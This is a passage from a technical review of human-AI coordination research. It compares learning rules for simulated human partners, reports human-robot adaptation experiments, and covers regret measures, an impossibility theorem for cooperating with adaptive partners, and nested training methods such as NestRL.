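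The sum runs over the earlier times t′ when the instance occurred, and d sets how fast memories fade. For each possible action, the person recalls instance i with a probability proportional to exp(Aᵢ/τ), where τ sets how strongly the most active memories dominate. The person then averages the remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

Chen and colleagues compared these formulas with neural networks given the same person's past decisions. One dataset came from 297 people who sorted emails into phishing and genuine. The networks matched individual people's choices better than the formulas did. This supports giving each simulated person their own memory, but emails don't change in response to the reader, so the result is only weak evidence about how two partners adapt to each other.

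Researchers also often run instance-based models with "tracing", where they fill the model's memory with the real person's choices and outcomes rather than the model's own. A simulated partner must build on its own choices instead, so small errors could accumulate over a long game.

### Switching to the partner's way: the bounded-memory model

Roboticists have developed a rule specifically for people who work with a machine. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) consider a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can detect the exit, but a newcomer doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way.

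The bounded-memory adaptation model describes what this person does next. It starts from a set of modes, where a mode is a complete way of doing the task together that specifies both sides' actions. Here there are two, one for each direction of turning. At each step, the simulated person does the following:

1. Look back over the last k steps and ignore everything earlier.
2. Find the mode that the robot followed most often in those steps, μR, and the mode that the person followed most often, μH.
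3. If they differ, switch to μR with probability α, and otherwise stay with μH.

The number α is the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 (never gives way) to 1 (gives way at the first opportunity). In the full model, the person also has a small probability of taking a random action from some other mode.

The bounded-memory partner responds only to what the robot does, without considering which mode works better. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), an overview of the researchers' work, also describes a different model, in which people choose the best response to the robot's last action and may learn the true payoffs by watching what happens. A robot can teach such a person by failing on purpose, which would be pointless with a bounded-memory partner.

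If k is too small, the robot can misread the person's behavior. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time. When the person then returned to their original direction, the robot had just tried that direction, so it concluded that the person was giving way. With k = 3, it correctly concluded that the person was insisting. But a longer memory gives the robot more histories to plan for. With two modes, there are 4 possible records of who followed which mode when k = 1, and 64 when k = 3.

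### The same five rounds under four rules

Suppose the simulated person pulls the second lever in each of the first five rounds. The agent pulls the second lever in rounds 1 and 2 and the fourth in rounds 3, 4 and 5, so the pair scores twice and then misses three times. The table shows the probability that the person pulls the fourth lever in round 6.

| After round | Roth-Erev | Fictitious play | Instance-based | Bounded memory |
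|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

(The settings are illustrative. Propensities and counts start at 1 for each lever. The instance-based person starts with one imagined outcome of 0.5 for each lever, with d = 0.5, τ = 1 and no noise. The bounded-memory person has k = 3 and α = 0.5, and never acts at random.)

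Under Roth-Erev, the misses have no effect because a payoff of zero adds nothing, so the person will try the fourth lever only by chance. If half of the missed payoffs also counted, as in the mixed rule, that probability after round 5 would be about 0.45 instead of 0.25. A person using fictitious play is tied between the two levers after round 4 and certain to switch after round 5. The instance-based person switches a round earlier because recent misses are easier to recall than old successes. The bounded-memory person ignores the first miss because the second lever is still the agent's most common choice in the last three rounds. After that, the person has an even chance of switching each time.

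The rules differ much more if the pair has a longer history. Suppose they score 20 times before the agent changes levers. A Roth-Erev person then has less than a 5% chance of trying the fourth lever in any round. A fictitious-play person takes 21 misses to switch for certain, and an instance-based person takes nine. The bounded-memory person still has an even chance of switching after two misses. An agent trained with bounded-memory partners could therefore learn that old habits are as easy to change as new ones.

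### How a robot infers adaptability while acting

A robot estimates α from how the person responds to disagreement. In the table-carrying task, the robot starts by giving equal probability to α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It learns nothing about α from the first disagreement, because the person hasn't yet seen which way the robot wants to turn. If the person then stays with their own direction, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person switches instead, the robot gets the same probabilities in reverse order, and the average rises to 0.75.

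The robot has to decide whether to keep insisting while it learns how adaptable the person is. Nikolaidis and colleagues model this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can observe part of the situation (the table's angle and the recent modes) but not the rest (the person's adaptability). The solution is a policy that accounts for both task progress and the value of learning more about the person.

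A simplified calculation shows how this works. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the better goal is worth 20 and the other 15, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Suppose the task ends as soon as the two agree. Giving way now is worth 15. Insisting for one more step, and then giving way if the person still refuses, is worth

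0.9 × (20m + 15(1 − m))

where m is the average estimate of α. This is more than 15 if m is above one third. The robot should therefore insist at first, when m is 0.5, and give way after one refusal, when m is 0.25.

The same paper describes how to estimate α from recorded games by dividing the number of times a person switched to the robot's mode by the number of disagreements. A developer could draw each simulated person's α from the distribution of these estimates instead of guessing it.

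### Do people follow the robot, and do they still trust it?

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the table-carrying robot online with 69 people, who watched videos of it and clicked buttons to turn the table. All of them had initially preferred the worse goal. One group worked with a robot that used mutual adaptation, insisting or giving way depending on its estimate of α. A second group's robot always insisted on the better goal. The third group's robot used one-way adaptation, learning each person's preference by swapping roles with them (cross-training) and then following it.

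In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm toward one of two bottles. Each person chose a bottle, and the researchers made the other one the better goal, with a reward of 11 instead of 10. The person's inputs didn't move the arm directly, so a robot rewarded only for reaching a bottle could have ignored them. The researchers therefore penalized the robot 0.32 for each step of disagreement. Ignoring any discounting, the penalty for four steps of clear disagreement exceeds the better bottle's 1-point advantage.

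The person also has to work out which bottle the robot is aiming for, since an arm moving straight ahead could be going to either. The probability that the person switches is therefore α times the probability they assign to the robot heading for the other bottle.

| | Table carrying | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the better goal, mutual adaptation | 57% | 56% (9 of 16) in the last trial |
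| Switched to the better goal, one-way adaptation | 26% | 12% (2 of 17) in any trial |
| Trust, mutual compared with one-way | Not worse, with a margin of half a point on a 5-point scale | No significant difference |
| Trust, mutual compared with a robot that always insisted | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.010) |

In both experiments, mutual adaptation led more people to the better goal than one-way adaptation did. In the bottle task, the robot that always insisted necessarily earned the most, but people trusted it less than the mutually adaptive robot, which had an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5.

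The trust results are weaker than the performance results. In the bottle experiment, the researchers told people in the two adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report warning the group whose robot always insisted, so the warning could account for some of the difference in trust. A non-significant difference between groups of about 17 people also doesn't establish that trust was equal.

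### Is adaptability a fixed trait?

The model treats α as fixed during a task. To test whether it stays fixed for longer, the researchers split the table-carrying task into two parts for 43 people and reset the robot's estimate between them. Everyone who had adapted in the first part kept to the better goal in the second. Only 13% of those who had insisted on their own way changed their minds, even though their trust in the robot had risen. Those who had insisted had also become more confident that they could complete the task, which fits a reinforcement rule, since their own way had worked and they repeated it.

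Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. But only half of those who had adapted did so again, and behavior in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second. Several of the people who insisted gave the robot's earlier behavior as their reason. One wrote that the robot had given way before, "and I thought it would this time too".

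None of the four rules has a simulated person predict how the robot would respond if they refused to move, as these people did. Fictitious play predicts the robot's actions from how often it has taken them before. A simulated person with a fixed α can't learn that refusing works, so tests with one would overestimate how well a robot that gives way performs with real people over repeated tasks.

Adaptability also depends on how the robot communicates. In the experiment on verbal communication, with 151 people, 60% adapted when the robot only turned the table. When it could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", 100% adapted, and trust was equivalent. When it could instead say that it thought it knew the best way, 79% adapted, which wasn't significantly more than with no speech, and several people doubted that it was telling the truth. The researchers model responses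 to commands with a separate probability, called compliance, so a simulated person who can hear the robot needs at least one value for adaptability and another for compliance.

### What each rule can reproduce

| Rule | Shorter descriptions | Separate habits for each partner | Forgetting | Stubbornness | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth-Erev | No | With separate propensities | Only if added | Grows with past success | Slows with practice |
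| Fictitious play | No | With separate counts | Only if added | Grows with the length of the history | Slows as counts build up |
| Instance-based | No | With the partner as part of the situation | Gradual | Grows with past success, then fades | Slower after a long history |
| Bounded memory | No | Only within the last k steps | Total after k steps | Set by α from the start | The same after any history longer than k |

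People in the table-carrying experiments often insisted on their own way before it had succeeded. Only the bounded-memory model has a setting that directly represents this. The other three can approximate it with a strong starting preference, but then the simulated person would also be slow to learn for other reasons.

Any of the rules can easily keep separate records for each partner, but that isn't enough, because people carry over part of what they have learned to a new partner. The instance-based rule could reproduce this if it treated the partner's identity as one feature of the situation, because memories of other partners would still count, but less. Nobody seems to have tested this version against data from people who change partners.

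### The objection about long descriptions

The Bayesian modelers' main objection to simple rules, reflected in the first column of the table, is that reinforcing a long description only makes the speaker more likely to repeat it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some earlier models avoided this problem by giving speakers a fixed chance of dropping a random word. But in a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine, people who repeatedly described the same items for an imagined future reader didn't shorten their descriptions, and some grew longer. Random dropping would have shortened them. Even if dropping depended on feedback, the rule still wouldn't explain why speakers initially choose long descriptions.

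Hawkins and colleagues object to tying the probability of an action directly to its past payoffs, with no estimate of what the words mean to the partner. They don't object to reinforcement learning as such. A reinforcement learner could include such an estimate, but it would then be much less simple.

The usual argument for simpler learning rules is that many simulated partners never have to describe anything. A partner who only chooses a lever or a side of the hallway has no long description to shorten, and a Roth-Erev partner stores only one number per action. Hawkins and colleagues think the computation needed to simulate models like theirs has probably helped make simpler rules popular.

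There is also some evidence that simple rules are good enough for such choices. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) simulates a game in which two players each head for one of two rewards, one larger than the other, and get nothing if they pick the same one. The simulated players have built-in reflexes for approaching rewards and avoiding collisions. At the start of each round, a basic reinforcement learner chooses a player's target based only on whether that player got the larger reward, the smaller one or nothing in the last round. These players reached human levels of efficiency (the share of the available reward that a pair earned) and fairness (how close the two came to getting the larger reward equally often).

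However, both measures reflect a pair's results and not the behavior that produced them. Two players who take strict turns getting the larger reward can score the same as two who each get it half the time in no particular order, but only the first pair follows a pattern that an agent can learn.

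## What does an agent miss if its partners never change?

Each of the learning rules above produces a simulated person who changes with experience, but developers usually train agents with stationary partners instead. Although this often works quite well, an agent can't learn from stationary partners that its choices affect what a partner does later.

### What stationary partners teach

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, made an influential case for training with a model of a person. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and used behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict a player's next action from the current state of the game. They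 trained an agent with the resulting simulated person and tested it with a second one, built from separate recordings.

An agent can learn when to lead and when to follow from a partner that never learns anything. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person used for testing. An agent trained with a simulated person did much better in that test. With 60 real people, it beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go around in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a simulated person insisted on the shorter path when fetching a soup, but tended to go along with the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

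The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because people learned to work around the self-play agents. In one cramped kitchen, for example, these agents kept to a particular delivery route even when someone was standing in the way, and people figured this out and moved. The simulated person couldn't learn to do this because it chose each action from the current state alone. Testing with a partner that doesn't adapt can therefore underrate an agent that people could learn to work with. The researchers also point out that their own agent couldn't learn to use human adaptation, since it had never encountered any.

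Stationary partners can also teach an agent which parts of a task depend on the partner. In situation A of the lever game, with its one good lever, the rules determine what to do. In situation B, the agent also has to know the partner's convention. Shih and colleagues separate these two kinds of knowledge by giving the agent a task module, which it uses with everybody, and a partner module for each partner. The agent multiplies their outputs to get its policy:

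π(a | s) ∝ g_task(a | s) · g_partner(a | z)

Here z is a set of numbers that the task module calculates from the state s and passes to the partner module. During training, a penalty pushes the task module's output toward the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. In situation A, this average puts all the probability on the first lever. In B, if half the partners pull the second lever and half pull the fourth, it puts a probability of 0.5 on each, and the partner module decides between them. When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. It can then pull the first lever immediately in A and only has to try two levers in B.

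The same researchers tested whether people keep their conventions when the task changes. They gave 23 pairs five tries at each of three situations, then moved them to a new task. On their first try at the new task, the pairs coordinated much better when the two good levers were the same as before than when they were a new combination. This suggests that a fixed convention reasonably describes a pair that has already settled on one. But it leaves out how the pair reached it. The hand-designed partners in the paper's simulations pick one of the good levers and stick to it, so the agent only has to find out which one they picked.

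Training with frozen partners is still common. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a population of partners by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, then freeze them and train a new agent with them. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents, and participants rated it the most adaptable. However, each participant played only 200 time steps with each agent, which left people little time to change in response to their partner.

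### A partner who changes on schedule

Some researchers do test agents with partners whose behavior changes. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to work with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. The model's input includes a record of the last five episodes (complete games), and it learned to predict the best response to the partner in that record. Its weights stay fixed during play, so everything it learns about a new partner is in the record.

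To test how well CooT handles a change of partner, the researchers switched its partner after a few episodes. They used three partners: an active one that had been penalized in training for standing still, a still one that had been rewarded for it, and one that avoided picking up dishes. They counted how many episodes CooT needed to earn as much as it normally did with the new partner.

| Pair of partners | Episodes to recover, first to second | Episodes to recover, second to first |
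|---|---|---|
| Active and still | 6 | 5 |
| Active and dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still and dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

Recovery takes 3.67 episodes on average. The slower recoveries are weak evidence that CooT can recognize a change of partner, because its record contains nothing about the old partner after five episodes, and it might only have needed the old episodes to drop out. Recoveries in one or two episodes are better evidence, because most of the record is still out of date at that point, unless CooT's behavior with the old partner happened to suit the new one as well.

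This experiment measures how well an agent tracks a change that it didn't cause. The researchers decided when to replace the partner, regardless of what CooT did. If we treat the two partners as one who changes style at a set time, that partner is stationary in the sense defined earlier, because its behavior depends on the round number but not on how the agent has acted.

What an agent should do depends on whether its partner changes on a schedule or in response to the agent. Suppose a partner in the lever game pulls the second lever for ten rounds and the fourth lever from then on. If an experimenter scheduled the switch, the agent can only notice it and follow. If the partner switched because the agent had tried the fourth lever in rounds 9 and 10, the agent could have caused the switch much earlier. The record of play could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, the agent would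 have to act differently and see whether the partner's behavior changed too. An agent trained only with scheduled changes has no reason to try this, and might accept the first convention it finds.

Wang and colleagues also had 36 people each play eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. CooT had the highest average return, at 63.5 compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner. The participants had time to adapt, but an average return doesn't show how much of the result came from CooT's adjustments and how much from theirs.

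### Two ways to measure regret

Researchers often evaluate a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned with the best fixed strategy. When partners adapt, regret depends on how one assumes they would have responded to that strategy.

External regret assumes that the partner would have done exactly the same thing. Let aₙ and bₙ be the actions of the agent and the partner in round n, and let G(a, b) be the payoff. Over s rounds, the external regret is the expected value of

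(1/s) · Σ [ G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ) ]

for whichever fixed action e makes this largest. The partner's actions bₙ are the same in both terms. This is reasonable if the partner is "oblivious", meaning that it pays no attention to the agent's past actions, as with a scheduled switch.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when the other side adapts. It compares the agent's results with those of a different sequence of actions, but assumes the partner would still have reacted to the original sequence, which is unrealistic if the partner adapts. An algorithm could even keep its regret low by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always provokes the partner into a response that is equally bad for everything the agent could do, the agent can keep repeating that action without adding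 to its regret.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a measure that avoids this problem, called adaptive regret. It equals

V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

for the best alternative strategy e. Here π is the agent's strategy, φ is the partner's, and V is the average payoff per round over an endless game. The partner gets to react to e from the very first round. (Arora and colleagues call their version for games of limited length "policy regret".)

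### A mistake that the agent can't undo

Loftin and Oliehoek show the difference with a small game. The agent can go left or right, and the partner can go left, go right or play safe. (These labels replace the paper's symbols.) The payoffs are:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

There are two possible partners. The left partner goes left as long as the agent does, but plays safe for the rest of the game if the agent ever goes right. The right partner follows the same rule with left and right swapped. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy, because a single wrong move triggers a permanent punishment.

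If the agent knew which partner it had, it could earn 2 per round by always going left with the left partner or always going right with the right partner. But it has to make its first move without knowing, and if it guesses wrong, it can never average more than 1 per round.

Let q be the probability that the agent goes left in the first round. Its long-run average is at most 1 + q with the left partner and 2 − q with the right partner, so its adaptive regret is at least 1 − q with the left partner and q with the right. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 0.5. The agent can do no better than flip a coin and stick with the result, which earns 1.5 on average with either partner.

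External regret captures almost none of this loss. Suppose the agent always goes left and has the right partner. It earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for 99 points in 100 rounds. If the partner's actions are held fixed, going right would have earned 2 in the first round and 1 in each later round, because "safe" pays 1 whatever the agent does. That totals 101 points, so the external regret is 0.02 per round. But the partner would have acted differently if the agent had gone right from the start, and the agent would have earned 200 points, which is 1.01 more per round than it earned by going left.

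Loftin and Oliehoek concede that a partner who punishes a teammate forever for one mistake may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting. They still think it reasonable to imagine someone who switches to a safe but worse way of working if their teammate does something unexpected at first.

### A partner who takes longer and longer to win over

Partners who always forgive can cause problems too. Suppose the partner in the same game uses fictitious play, the counting rule from the last section. The partner goes left if the agent has gone left in more than half of the rounds so far, and right if the agent has gone left in fewer than half.

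Suppose the agent instead goes left for 10 rounds and then switches to right. The partner keeps going left for the next 10 rounds, and the agent earns nothing. The counts are then tied, and one round later the partner switches to right and stays there, so the agent earns 2 per round from then on. If the agent had first gone left for 1,000 rounds, it would have earned nothing for 1,000 rounds before the partner switched.

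The agent therefore can't evaluate an option by testing it for a set number of rounds. A 100-round test would give the right answer early in the game, but after 1,000 rounds of going left, the same test would make going right look worthless, even though its long-run value is 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek use this example to separate two assumptions about partners. A partner is "flexible" if some fixed length of test gives a good estimate of an option's long-run value, whatever happened before. A partner is "open-ended" if an agent that commits to an option forever will eventually get its full value, whatever happened before, with no limit on how long this takes. A fictitious-play partner is open-ended but not flexible, while a grim-trigger partner is neither. The bounded-memory person from the last section is flexible if their adaptability is above zero, because they take no longer to adapt after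 20,000 rounds than after 20.

Several algorithms can achieve low adaptive regret with flexible partners. Arora and colleagues describe a simple one for partners whose response depends only on the agent's last m actions. The agent groups its rounds into batches, repeats the same action throughout a batch, and treats the batch's average payoff as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect what the agent did before it, which is at most 10% of the data when m = 3 and each batch has 30 rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that the other side's response depends only on the agent's last m policies, so the response stops changing once the agent has kept the same policy for m episodes in a row.

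### Why no algorithm works with every adaptive partner

Fictitious play keeps a complete count of the past, so these guarantees don't cover it. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask whether an agent could succeed under the weaker assumption that its partner is open-ended. Their main theorem is that no algorithm can succeed with all such partners.

The theorem uses a game like situation B with more good levers. There are N levers, and the players score 1 if they pull the same one and 0 if they don't. The agent knows the rules and only has to do as well as somebody who pulls one lever forever. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

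½ · [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. Ignoring δ, this is about 0.06 points per round with 3 levers, 0.32 with 10 and 0.48 with 100. With two levers the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out success there.

The proof starts with algorithms that eventually settle on one lever. If the partner pulls levers at random, the agent will almost certainly have settled by some round τ. At least one of the N levers has a probability of no more than 1/N of being the one it settles on. The difficult partner plays at random until round τ, and from then on copies the agent only if the agent has just pulled that unlikely lever. The agent has probably settled on another lever by then, so it keeps scoring 1/N and never learns that the partner would copy the unlikely one. With 10 levers, it averages at most about 0.2, while an agent that always pulled the unlikely lever would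 average 1.

An agent could avoid this trap by exploring forever, but then a different partner can defeat it. Each time the agent moves to a new lever, this partner works out how long the agent is likely to stay there, plays at random for that long, and then starts to match it. If the agent committed to any lever, it would soon score 1 in every round. But it almost always leaves before the partner starts matching it, so every lever seems to be worth 1/N. The partner chooses its waiting times more cautiously as the game goes on, which keeps the chance that the agent ever outlasts one of them below δ. With 10 levers, the agent loses about 0.9 per round.

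An algorithm could also decide at random whether to settle or to keep exploring. If it explores forever with probability γ, it loses at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ with the partner designed for settlers and at least γ · [(N − 1)/N − δ] with the partner designed for explorers. Changing γ to reduce one of these lower bounds raises the other, and balancing them gives the theorem's bound.

These difficult partners all forgive any mistake, and the explorer's partner would even cooperate fully on every lever. The agent fails because it can't tell a partner who will never join it from one who is about to.

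### How far the theorem applies

The theorem is about the worst case. For each algorithm, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner designed to defeat that particular algorithm, and the partner needs to know the algorithm to predict when the agent will give up. A person wouldn't know the algorithm and would have no motive to exploit it, because in a shared task they would lose points too. The proof allows the partner to use any strategy and ignores what the partner earns.

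The game is also infinitely long. This helps the agent in one way, because no finite number of bad rounds affects its long-run average, yet it still fails. But the partner also needs endless play to keep the agent waiting. The theorem gives no figure for how much an agent would lose over the 50 or 100 rounds a person might play.

The full theorem also holds only if one allows partners that no computer program could implement. This is because, if the algorithm decides at random whether to settle, its partner may have to solve a prediction problem that no program can be guaranteed to finish. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could succeed with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

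In my terms the theorem would be easy to dismiss if it depended only on such oddities, but the fictitious-play example doesn't.

A partner can make any fixed-length test misleading just by counting what the agent has done, without any information about the agent's algorithm.

### Assuming that partners adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek propose addressing this problem by assuming that partners adapt rationally. One version assumes that people avoid needless complexity, so they adapt only if they expect it to increase their reward. For example, someone who is certain that the agent will always go left has no use for a grim-trigger strategy, because always going left earns the same reward. If they instead think the agent is equally likely to always go left or always go right, they have a good reason to watch and adjust.

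Another version limits how deeply people reason about each other. A level-0 player's strategy is stationary, a level-1 player adapts to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player takes into account how a level-1 partner adapts, and so on. This leaves only strategies that are a best response to something the agent might plausibly do. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a training method. Its agents did better than those from earlier methods when paired with either adaptive programs or people.

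Rationality alone may not be enough, however. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) defines a group of partners by two requirements. Each member must learn to respond well to whoever they play with, and any two members must do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium beats for both players. The paper considers two standards for responding well. The first is low external regret, but the researchers doubt that most people learn in a way that guarantees this. They think it more realistic that people model their partner from past behavior and act on that model, so the second standard only requires a player to do about as well as fictitious play would have.

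A group can meet both requirements and still be hard for an outsider to join. For example, its members could begin every game with a secret sequence of moves and cooperate only with partners who know it. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, prove that the two requirements don't guarantee cooperation with a stranger. The agent also needs recordings of how the group's members play with each other.

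The proposed agent imitates a member of the group for the opening rounds, until the pair has found a good way of playing. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best response is about as good for the partner as what they were already doing. A partner who learns well will either continue as before or find something better. Imitating only the opening takes much less data than imitating a whole game, but it can still take a lot. If each player has two actions, there are 1,024 possible openings of five rounds and more than a million of ten rounds, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows about as fast.

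Even with those recordings, behavior cloning as Carroll and colleagues used it couldn't reproduce an opening in which each move depends on the moves before it, because their simulated person's moves depend only on the current state.

### Choosing which learners to simulate

No agent can prepare for every adaptive partner, so a developer has to choose which ones to include in training. The table compares four adaptive partners in a lever game with two good levers. The agent and its partner have been pulling the same lever, and the agent now tries the other one.

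| Simulated partner | Misses before the partner follows, after 20 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | If the agent goes back after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Never follows | Never follows | They coordinate again |
| Bounded memory (k = 3, α = 0.5) | 3 on average | 3 on average | They coordinate again |
| Fictitious play | Up to 21 | Up to 1,001 | They coordinate again |
| Grim trigger | Never follows | Never follows | The partner never returns |

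Each of these partners would teach the agent something different. With stationary partners, the agent learns that trying to change a convention wastes points. With bounded-memory partners, it learns that a few misses are enough to change one, and with grim-trigger partners, that it should never experiment. What it learns from fictitious-play partners depends on the length of the training games. If they end after 30 rounds, the agent will never see a partner give up a habit of 20 rounds, and may conclude that such habits can't change.

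The choice of simulated learners is therefore an assumption about people, even if the developer makes it only for convenience, and so is the choice of settings within a rule. In the CHAI model, for example, the forgetting rate β limits how much weight an old convention can have, and so how long the agent must persist to replace it. Existing data can rule out some choices. In the table-carrying experiments, some people switched to the robot's way and others kept insisting on their own, so a simulator in which everybody is equally adaptable would be wrong. But those experiments were too short to show whether a person would abandon a habit of 1,000 rounds after three misses or after 1,000. An agent trained on the wrong answer would give up too soon or persist too long.

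## How are agents trained with partners that adapt?

The simplest way to give an agent an adaptive partner is co-training, in which a second agent learns alongside it and both keep updating their policies. But the two can come to depend on habits that nobody else shares. Suppose one cook in a shared kitchen happens to step left before fetching a potato. The other learns to read the step as "potato", which makes the step useful, so the first cook keeps doing it. After many games, the pair may rely on an arbitrary signal that a newcomer wouldn't understand.

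Developers therefore seem forced to choose between stationary partners, who never react, and co-trained partners, who react in ways that don't carry over to new partners. NestRL, the training method of Biswas and colleagues, is meant to avoid both problems. Such attempts are still uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found two-way adaptation in only 7.

### Private signals in a kitchen with three salads

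Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. A divider splits the kitchen, with one cook on each side. The pair can make any of three salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, or tomato and carrot. The convention is which salad they choose, and they can't talk. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side. Both cooks chop their ingredient and put it on a shared plate, and then the cook on the right delivers it. An episode lasts 40 steps and succeeds if the pair delivers a salad in that time. Each pair plays rounds of five episodes.

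The researchers co-trained agents in nine separate runs. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but only 18.75% with new partners. Part of this drop occurs because agents from different runs can settle on different salads. If nine agents split evenly among three salads, only a quarter of the pairings between runs would share one, so the success rate would be just 25% even if those pairs always succeeded. Private signals probably explain much of the remaining drop, since agents that had settled on the same salad still often failed together.

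### Training one level at a time

NestRL replaces co-training with nested training, in which each level of agents learns from frozen policies one level below.

1. *Level 0: cooks with fixed habits.* The researchers wrote three simple programs, one for each salad. Each program makes its own salad by the shortest route, whatever the other cook does.
2. *Level 1: the simulated people.* These are neural networks that learn by reinforcement to work with all three level-0 cooks. Nothing tells them which cook they have, so they must work it out from its behavior. The researchers used ten of these networks for the next step and kept ten others for testing.
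3. *Level 2: the agent.* It learns by reinforcement to work with the ten level-1 partners, whose weights are now frozen.

Loftin and Oliehoek had suggested levels like these after proving that no algorithm can succeed with every adaptive partner. Freezing a level lets it influence the levels above it without being influenced by them. A level-2 agent may learn to exploit a level-1 partner's quirks, but the partner's weights are fixed, so it can't learn to reward the agent's quirks in return and the two can't develop a signal together.

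### How frozen weights can still adapt

A level-1 partner reacts to the agent because its network has a memory. At each step t, a recurrent encoder (a network that updates an internal summary as new information comes in) condenses the history into a list of numbers, and the partner chooses its action from that list and its current view of the kitchen:

zₜ = f(hₜ)

aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ contains everything the partner has observed and done so far, zₜ is the summary, oₜ is the current observation and aₜ is the action. The functions f and π stay fixed after training, but zₜ keeps changing during play. For example, zₜ differs depending on whether the agent just picked up an onion or a carrot, so the partner may fetch lettuce in one case and a tomato in the other.

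How much the partner carries over between episodes depends on when the program clears this memory. In NestRL, the memory can span all five episodes. In LIAM, one of the methods Biswas and colleagues used for comparison, the program clears it after every episode. A level-1 partner built with LIAM can therefore adapt to the agent within an episode, but it is stationary if we count each episode as a round.

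### Fixed partners and nested training compared

Biswas and colleagues trained six kinds of network in two ways, with the level-0 cooks or with level-1 partners. The table shows how often each agent succeeded with level-1 partners held out from training.

| Network | What is distinctive about it | Trained with fixed partners | Nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partner | 56% | 83% |
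| Generalist | Memory only | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summarizes the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | Learns its summary from task rewards alone | 63% | 82% |

The agents trained on fixed partners succeeded in about 95% of episodes with level-0 partners, so they had learned the cooking, but they lacked a way to handle a partner who was also adjusting. Nested training helped all six networks, which suggests that the gain comes from the choice of partners rather than the design of a particular network. The table can't be used to rank the networks, however, because the researchers tested each one with level-1 partners built on the same kind of network.

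LIAMX has the lowest score in one column and the highest in the other. With a level-0 partner, the salad is the same in every episode, so an agent that remembers earlier episodes may learn to count on that. This would hurt it with partners who change, but memory would help an agent that had trained with such partners. This explanation is only a guess from two numbers, but it fits the concern that an agent trained with stationary partners learns to draw the wrong conclusions from earlier episodes.

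The researchers found a similar pattern in another game, where two agents on a grid can collect an item only if they stand next to it and load it at the same moment. All agents faced the same held-out partners. NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes, compared with 38 to 58% for agents trained on fixed partners.

### Two cooks who both wait

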